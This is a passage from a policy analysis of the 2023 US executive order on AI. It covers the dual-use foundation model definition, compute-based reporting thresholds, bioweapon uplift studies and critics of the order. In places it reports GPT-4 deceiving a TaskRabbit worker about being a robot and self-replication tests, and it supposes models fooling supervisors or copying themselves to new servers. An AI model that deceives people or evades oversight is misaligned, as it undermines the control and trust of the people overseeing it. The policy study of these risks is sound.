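The last condition is harder to assess. On CBRN weapons, OpenAI's red teamers had found that GPT-4 saved them hours of research, but section 3(k) concerns non-experts, and many of the red teamers had advanced degrees. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how far the model lowered the barrier for a beginner. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" with biological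 attacks that would cause pandemics. Two months earlier, however, Anderljung and colleagues had written that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Both could be right if the models gave some help but did not substantially lower the barrier. Alstott's written testimony included no test results showing how much they helped.

GPT-4 does not seem to fit the order's cyber example, because it could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. As for evading human control, it had falsely told a TaskRabbit worker that it was not a robot, but the worker was not supervising it. The Alignment Research Center also found it ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources.

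OpenAI's published tests do not show whether someone could easily have modified GPT-4, since the Alignment Research Center could not give the model extra training. On the public evidence, GPT-4 met the first four conditions and probably not the fifth, though it is quite uncertain whether a modified version would have met the fifth. Scharre named GPT-4 as an example of the kind of model the White House had in mind, but he called the three dangers "somewhat speculative" and saw only early signs of them in the best models.

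The definition had less practical effect because officials used computing power as the interim trigger for reporting. They set the threshold at 10^26 operations to catch future models and leave out existing ones. Scharre cited leaked information that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold.

### Who wrote the definition

Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. According to his profile, he chaired a White House meeting on AI that was scheduled three times a week. Regular participants included Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council; and Arati Prabhakar, the head of the science and technology office. National security officials worried that military uses of AI could spread from China and Russia to smaller countries and terrorists. Economic policy officials feared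 that foreign governments would copy American rules and smother American companies. Biden also asked his cabinet to study how to classify the power of new models, a problem close to the one section 3(k) was meant to solve.

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network that Elizabeth Kelly had been "a key partner in the executive order". Kelly later led the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body the government set up after the order. An official told ABC News that Biden was involved throughout the drafting. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), his final review in the Oval Office on 26 October was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70.

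In that story, Reed spoke mostly about fake images and cloned voices. He said elsewhere that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". Concern about scams and fake media helps explain the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content, but not why the drafters chose weapons, hacking and loss of control for section 3(k), which mentions neither.

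RAND is a more likely source. Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House before joining RAND. In his testimony, six weeks before the order, he warned about biological, nuclear and cyber weapons and proposed security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, overstated the overlap when he claimed that the order included all six of Alstott's proposals. Alstott wanted independent assessments and the power to hold back unsafe models, whereas Biden required companies to report their own test results.

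The definition is in section 3 and the reporting rules are in section 4, so the drafts Cruz describes may not have included the definition. Alstott also did not mention models deceiving people in the testimony. Critics later accused groups with funding ties to AI companies of steering the administration's policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) published records about Buchanan's hiring, but they do not concern the definition.

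The closest match for the third example is in the July white paper, where Anderljung and colleagues listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among the abilities that could make a model dangerous. In October, the White House wrote of "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The other three items on the white paper's list are help for non-experts with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and personalised disinformation, the last of which is absent from section 3(k). The paper also gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold.

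The close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters may have copied from the paper, or someone may have supplied similar wording to both groups. Neither Reed nor the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, explained the phrase in the Associated Press story, and whoever wrote it remains unidentified. Reed recalled watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, with Biden at Camp David, and said the president "saw plenty more to worry about". The film may have added to Biden's concern, but the white paper is a much more likely source of the wording.

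## What developers had to report, and which models were covered

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed that they intended to. Officials decided which companies had to report based on how much computation went into training a model. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but may not know what the model can do until months after training ends.

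### The Defense Production Act

Biden compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for securing supplies for national defence. Presidents of both parties have used it. Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase production, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). The order did not cite a particular section of the act. The law firm Covington thought the most relevant was 50 U.S.C. 4555, which lets the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department later relied on that section.

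It is not obvious why the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply, should let the government ask whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and intelligence equipment already used AI, so the government had to know which companies could build the strongest models and whether those models were reliable enough for military products. It also argued that the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies and terrorists who might use the same models to develop weapons. This second argument has less to do with supply, but the act's definition of national defence includes "homeland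 security", which gives it some support.

### What companies had to hand over

Under the White House text, companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and how they protected that training from physical and cyber attacks
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

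Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they had never trained a model.

The red-team results were eventually supposed to come from tests based on NIST guidance, which was due in July 2024. Until NIST had written it, companies had to include the results of any tests on the four subjects in the interim reporting list:

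- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- self-replication or propagation.

The third item is hard to interpret on its own, because a robot arm that moves a flask and an online campaign that changes how people vote both influence real events. The corresponding July commitment covers tool use and the control of physical systems, which suggests that the drafters had cases like the robot arm in mind.

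The order required developers of covered models to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". This wording doesn't require anyone to run a test, although Covington described the order as requiring red-teaming. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had nothing to report on that subject. Roll Call was therefore only partly right to describe the order as codifying the July commitments. The companies that signed in July had promised to test, and the order could make them report their results to the government. xAI, which had not signed, would also have had to report the results of any tests it ran on a covered model.

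Section 4.2 didn't give the government power to stop a release. Ben Buchanan said officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management. Officials could learn about a bad result from a developer's report, but they would have needed some other legal power to keep the model off the market.

### Four lists of dangers

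The table compares the interim list with the five areas in the July commitments, the examples in section 3(k), and the list in section 4.1(b). In that last section, the White House told the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, to develop tools for evaluating AI models.

| Risk | July commitments | Definition, section 3(k) | Interim reporting list, section 4.2 | Energy Department tools, section 4.1(b) |
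|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, for non-state actors | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes, and nonproliferation |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, with a caveat about defensive uses | Yes, if automated and powerful | Yes | Not by name |
| Use of tools | Yes, including control of physical systems | No | Yes | No |
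| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evasion of human control | No | Yes | No | No |
| Critical infrastructure and energy security | No | Not by name | No | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No | No |

Biological weapons are the only danger in all four columns. The interim list follows the first four July items in the same order and reuses some of their wording, such as the phrase about barriers to entry. The drafters almost certainly worked from the July text, but they removed chemical and radiological weapons from the first item and the operational use of cyberattacks from the second, and they left out the fifth item, bias and discrimination.

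The most puzzling omission from the interim list is chemical weapons. A model that could guide a beginner through making nerve gas might well have met the section 3(k) definition of a dual-use foundation model, yet the interim list did not require its developer to report the tests that showed this ability. The Commerce Department could still have asked for those results, because the order says that reports "shall include" the four subjects and does not exclude others.

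The definition's third example, evasion of human control, probably came instead from the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and the drafters don't seem to have reconciled it with the interim reporting list. A model that repeatedly fooled its supervisors in tests could count as a dual-use foundation model, but nothing on the list covers deception. If a model copied itself to a new server in full view of its operators, the list would cover the test, but the developer could argue that the model was not a dual-use foundation model because copying is not among the definition's examples.

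Nuclear weapons appear in the definition and the Energy Department's list, but not in either list of tests that companies ran themselves. Secrecy may explain this, because a proper test of nuclear weapons knowledge needs people who know the classified answers, and most of them work for the government. But the White House did not give this reason, and OpenAI had asked GPT-4 some nuclear questions without such help. "Nonproliferation", which appears only in the Energy Department's list, means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries or groups.

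### The compute thresholds

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, the requirements applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

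These figures are totals for the whole training run. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a copy of a WIRED magazine story, mistakenly gives the main threshold as operations per second. The order did set a speed threshold for computing clusters, which had to be reported if they could reach 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the same number of operations would take about 29 days.

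A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

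6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the main threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it. The reporting requirement therefore did not cover one of the most capable open models of its time, which anyone with enough hardware could download and retrain.

Evo 2 is a biology model that the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, released with its partners in February 2025. It learned to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, in a DNA sequence. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as a token:

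6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is about 22 times the biological threshold, but only about 2% of the main one. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides, comes out at almost exactly 10^23, so whether it was covered would have depended on an exact count. Neither version had to meet the requirement, because Trump had revoked the order a month before their release.

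Evo 2 also shows a mismatch between the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its compute threshold for biological models. The definition requires a model to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Evo 2 can handle many tasks in genetics, but it can't write an email or explain a contract. The smaller version also lacks the "tens of billions" of parameters the definition requires. If a model had to meet both the definition and a compute threshold, as Covington read the order, the biological threshold would have covered almost no models.

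The other reading is that crossing a threshold was enough by itself. Section 4.2(b) supports this reading because it requires compliance for "any model" above the threshold. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that leave a sentence with no effect. The drafters most likely wanted information about powerful biology models and did not notice, or did not mind, that their definition excluded most of them.

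### What the Commerce Department enforced

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey that day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", a far broader requirement than the order's. She didn't explain what her department would do with the answers.

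On 29 January, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report safety test results. The Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained the most powerful models on their machines.

Outsiders know little about what the survey produced. The bureau presumably received some answers, since it later mentioned companies that had completed the survey, but it had to keep those answers confidential. Nobody outside the government could therefore use the survey to check a company's claims. The July commitments, by contrast, called for public reports.

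The survey was a single request, but the order required reporting "on an ongoing basis", so the bureau proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024. The rule would have required companies, universities and individuals to email the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Anyone who had filed once and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters.

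The bureau also made some changes of substance:

- **Biology models.** It left models above the 10^23 threshold to a separate survey. This avoided the conflict with the definition without resolving it.
- **Training after the first stage.** It defined training to include later adjustment, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers. It did not spell out whether to add separate runs together. California later did so in its own law with a 10^26 threshold, which counts the original run and any later modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).
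- **Computing clusters.** It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre.
- **Other information.** It added a fourth reporting subject, covering anything else about a model's safety or reliability, or about risks to national security. The bureau presented this as something the order mandated, but the order contains only the first three.

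The bureau could have used the fourth subject to ask about chemical weapons or deception, which the interim list left out. But when it explained which dangerous capabilities it wanted to know about, it repeated the four subjects on the interim list, even though NIST's deadline for the guidance meant to replace them had passed.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It acknowledged that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the main threshold. It expected the survey to take new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or about two months of one person's work.

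### The comments and the end of the rule

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote that it understood and appreciated the bureau's efforts (CCIA, 2024). Several groups concerned with catastrophic risk supported the rule and wanted it to go further. The Future of Life Institute asked for a registry of large collections of AI chips and, eventually, security features on the chips to confirm their location. A registry would have let officials check what companies told them, which the proposed rule gave them little means to do.

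The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* backed the quarterly reporting schedule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also wanted companies to report significant surprises immediately (*Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*, 2024). The lack of such a requirement seems a real weakness in the proposal, because a company that discovered a week after filing that its model could copy itself to other machines might not have to report it for nearly three months.

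Others objected to the threshold itself. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, argued against using computation to decide which models the rule should cover. The center is a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose own submission, ITIF (2024), cites a paper by Sara Hooker, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, on the limits of compute thresholds.

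The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so federal reporting on dual-use foundation models never got beyond the survey stage. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the text only as a proposal. In a new order published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump then told officials to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

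### Computation as a stand-in for danger

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a company has to book chips and electricity in advance, so it can notify the government before training begins. An operation count is also harder to dispute than the order's phrase "high levels of performance". Because 10^26 operations cost so much, the threshold also spares small companies the paperwork.

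Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told WIRED that the requirement was proportionate. He said companies were spending billions on training and their chief executives were warning of superintelligence, so it seemed reasonable for the government to know what they were doing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute agreed but wanted much more, because "giant experiments" were running with almost no outside oversight.

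In the same article, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected that a model can be dangerous without crossing the threshold. Operation counts also don't show what a model learned. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data as a safety measure. The count would have been the same if they had included those viruses and trained for just as long. The unit is imprecise too, because the order counts a calculation with 8-bit numbers the same as one with more exact 16-bit numbers, even though the 16-bit calculation takes a chip longer.

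A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that such a threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but need less computation, while still covering older, inefficient ones. The foundation says algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using about 2 × 10^25 operations by December 2026, roughly what OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

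In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These models would have been below the 2023 threshold if it had still been in force and had not been lowered.

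*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, said that the figure included later training stages as well as the first, and called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. He guessed that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match Claude Fable 5, one of those models. If he is right, the old threshold would still cover some of the most important models, but probably not for long.

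The order anticipated this problem by telling the Commerce Department to keep its technical conditions up to date. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered both Llama 3.1 405B and, if the leaked figure is right, GPT-4. But each time officials lowered the threshold, they would bring in more companies, including some whose models pose little danger, and they would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

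Anthropic proposes combining several measures instead: testing what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, tracking how much AI contributes to building its successors, and giving independent evaluators access to the work inside laboratories. Such tests measure the dangers in section 3(k) much more directly than an operation count does. But they can't replace advance notice, because they require a trained model.

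## Critics of the catastrophic-risk categories

People who argued over compute thresholds assumed that some models would be dangerous enough to report. Other critics questioned the dangers themselves, the law Biden had used, or the people who had advised him. Those most worried about AI thought he had asked for far too little.

### Speculative dangers and present harms

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* called it "arguably unknown" whether biological attacks, hacking and self-replication were feasible even with the most advanced models. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, noted that a $5 million prize was still on offer for a model that could match a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It thought models were much further from being able to design weapons of mass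 destruction.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad was a poor measure of biological risk, because a model can solve geometry problems without knowing any virology. The order's reporting rules didn't assume that the models of the time were dangerous, since officials set the main threshold above the computing power used to train them.

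A different complaint was that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Vice President Harris came close to saying this in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. The next day she told reporters that disinformation was among the greatest threats to democracy, according to remarks quoted in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. Harris wanted officials to consider threats to individuals and communities as well as catastrophic threats to humanity as a whole.

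Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some NIST staff were reportedly angry that Paul Christiano had received a leading post at the new US AI Safety Institute, because they feared his beliefs about catastrophic risk would damage NIST's objectivity. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for self-replication.

The length of the order is the best reply to the complaint that catastrophic risks drew attention away from other issues. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 separate tasks for federal agencies, including 17 reports and 32 guidance documents. Many had nothing to do with weapons, such as the Labor Department's task of writing advice for employers on protecting workers' well-being. Chilson, head of AI policy at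 the Abundance Institute, meant the count as a criticism, but it also shows that the catastrophic categories took up a small part of the text. He noted, though, that news coverage had concentrated on the rules for large models, so the complaint applies more to the press than to the order's drafters. The list of tasks doesn't show whether the weapons work took staff or money from the rest.

### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

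Jeff Alstott of RAND told senators in September 2023 that existing models could assist biological attacks, but four months later RAND published an experiment whose results suggested otherwise.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers. For the main comparison, they wrote four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult, and gave each to three teams, 12 in all. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four biologists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security experts scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

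The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

The viability score penalises lopsided plans. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

The viability scores of the 12 main teams were as follows:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
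|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the four without one. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan came near the range the experts considered satisfactory.

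But 12 teams is a very small sample. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the chatbots' effect on the average score could have been anywhere from a drop of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Each score in the table also comes from a single team. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it scored lower than any other internet-only team.

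The three extra teams, all working on scenario 3 with a chatbot, suggest that who was on a team mattered more than the software. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last among the 15. The third, skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. But it had started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers.

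LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to the internet. The experiment therefore tested the chatbot with its safeguards in place, although officials were supposed to disregard safeguards under the order's definition. Mouton and colleagues also did not name the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023, and did not test laboratory work. They thought carrying out an attack would probably be harder than planning one. Terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017% (the report misprints this as 0.0001%), and the median death toll was zero.

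OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a study of 100 participants working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

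On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Participants with the model also gave somewhat more complete answers, but they finished no faster. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

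That last finding depends on a statistical correction. A researcher who runs many tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will probably get some false alarms. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each result must meet a 0.5% threshold. OpenAI applied the correction across its tasks and measures. It conceded in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only the total accuracy score.

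Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought OpenAI should have used that test because the study had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and so did not need to guard against searching through many comparisons for a chance result. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and that the chance of five coin flips all coming up tails is 1 in 32. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with the model and 1 of 25 without it.

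Marcus is right about the correction. In a test for catastrophic risk, missing a real effect can be much worse than raising a false alarm, and OpenAI agreed that ordinary significance tests put avoiding false alarms first. His other two arguments are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to contain better biologists, it would probably have done better on all five. The 4 to 1 split in successes is also weak evidence, because chance alone would give the GPT-4 group at least four of the five about 17% of the time.

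OpenAI's study did not quite test what the order covers, which is the help a model could give non-experts if its safeguards are disregarded. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, but the students had the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal. Giving students the special version would have been the closest match to the order.

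Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their results, because they tested planning and access to information rather than making a weapon. The grading may also have hidden some of the help the models gave. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who found nearly everything could score about the same as someone who found nothing. Walsh also saw a problem with how such studies are funded, because a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model, and a nonprofit may not get a version that answers without refusing.

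The objection was a reasonable description of the chatbots of 2023. The two studies showed no sign of a large effect, though they were too small to rule out a moderate one.

### Testing for evasion of human control

Cruz complained in his letter of "subjective, and amorphous harms". The National Taxpayers Union objected similarly to the order's phrase "safe, reliable, and effective AI", because the industry had not agreed on standards for it. Evasion of human control was the category most open to this criticism, though neither singled it out. Biologists can usually agree on whether someone has grown a virus, but it is much less clear whether a model has evaded oversight if it leaves an embarrassing mistake out of its report or ignores an instruction that its operator forgot giving.

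Supporters of testing conceded part of this criticism. Alstott told senators that the science of assessing AI for dangerous capabilities and explaining why models behave as they do was still in its infancy. He concluded that the government should require more tests, at regular intervals during training, when problems are cheaper to fix. A broad phrase in a definition can also work if an agency later turns it into particular tasks, and the order directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines. The Alignment Research Center had already done something similar with self-replication.

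The vagueness caused few practical problems while the order lasted. The interim reporting list left out deception, so no company had to work out what the phrase meant before filing a report.

### The reach of the Defense Production Act

Republicans criticized the legal basis of the reporting rules within weeks. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). He had used the act to make AI developers share information but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production.

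In February 2024, 20 states led by Sean Reyes, then the Utah Attorney General, objected in a letter to the Commerce Department. They argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order materials for military defence, but not supervise the development of a new technology. A month later, Representative Nancy Mace opened a hearing on the subject and expressed concern about a "dangerous precedent" (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

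Some of these critics exaggerated what the order required. Mace objected that developers had to tell the government if they were even considering building "novel AI systems", although the rules covered only very large models. The states wrote that companies had to "conduct various tests", but section 4.2 required them only to report the results of tests they had run.

At Mace's hearing, Chilson gave three reasons why the act could not support section 4.2. First, Congress passed it to increase defence production, and demands for confidential documents would produce only "reams of filings". Second, Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and a president could not pre-empt lawmakers with a general reference to an old statute. Third, the act is an emergency power, and he saw no emergency because AI had been developing for decades, the United States was ahead, and the order's "ongoing" duties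 had no end date.

The argument about emergencies is the weakest. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center brief that also concludes that Biden exceeded his powers, quotes the Defense Production Act's aim of meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". It also quotes the passage in Title VII that Biden probably relied on. That passage entitles a president to obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and to collect information for studies of industry. The power to force companies to put government orders first is separate and comes from Title I.

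Mehra bases her own argument on the act's purpose and history. Truman and Eisenhower used it to get critical goods for the Korean War, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to obtain ventilators. All of these uses concerned physical goods in short supply. She thought Trump went too far when he used the act to keep meat-packing plants open during the pandemic, as did Biden when he used it to speed up baby formula production. In her view, the AI order had an even looser connection to defence, because it dealt with speculative future threats and with problems such as discrimination and job losses.

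In Section 4.2 of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to collect information about weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication, not discrimination or job losses. Congress had by then added homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure to the act's definition of national defence. The demand for the location of large computing clusters looks like an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. The demand for safety test results is harder to defend, and a court could have ruled either way. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

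The precedent mattered again in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to a Lawfare article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the article called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's requests for information. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't cover AI, but it didn't make every demand lawful. Mace's worry about precedent has therefore held up better than the claim that Biden had no authority.

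### RAND and its funders

Cruz's letter of September 2024 cited a December 2023 Politico report on RAND's role in drafting the order. He also noted that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and another RAND researcher, Tasha McCauley, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz suspected that RAND had helped write rules that would protect established AI companies from competitors.

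He got one link wrong when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had, however, been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

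The accusation soon extended beyond RAND. In Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small group of donors, of which Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest. A spokesperson replied that the foundation believed technology had greatly improved human well-being and that much of its work supported scientific progress.

A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But according to Cruz, a few days before Biden signed it, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting. Both statements could be true if Matheny left the work to his staff. RAND also says that it screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses who pays for its published research, but those rules are of little help to outsiders when the work is a private draft for the White House.

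Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, from a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a grant doesn't prove that the donor dictated anyone's views.

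RAND's biology experiment also fits badly with Cruz's theory. If RAND had wanted to justify the order by exaggerating the danger of biological weapons, it probably would not have published a study three months later that found no measurable help from chatbots. Even proof of improper influence would not show that the dangers were unreal. The objection is stronger on disclosure, because the public still can't tell which sentences in the order outsiders supplied.

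### An order without a brake

The critics most worried about AI thought that reports were not enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted much closer oversight. Alstott had already outlined a possible version to senators, comparing it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Independent assessors would examine a model before training, during training and before release, and the government could hold the model back until the developer fixed any serious problem. He warned that once a developer publishes a model in full, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped".

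Biden's order had no such restraint. Alstott also wanted screening of all synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA). The order made screening a condition of federal research funding, so it did not cover buyers who used only private money.

The best defence of the weaker approach is that Biden probably could not have done much more by himself. If the Defense Production Act barely supported a demand for test results, it was very unlikely to support a general power to block releases. Congress, which Alstott was addressing, could have created that power but did not do so while the order was in force.

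### The three dangers in later models

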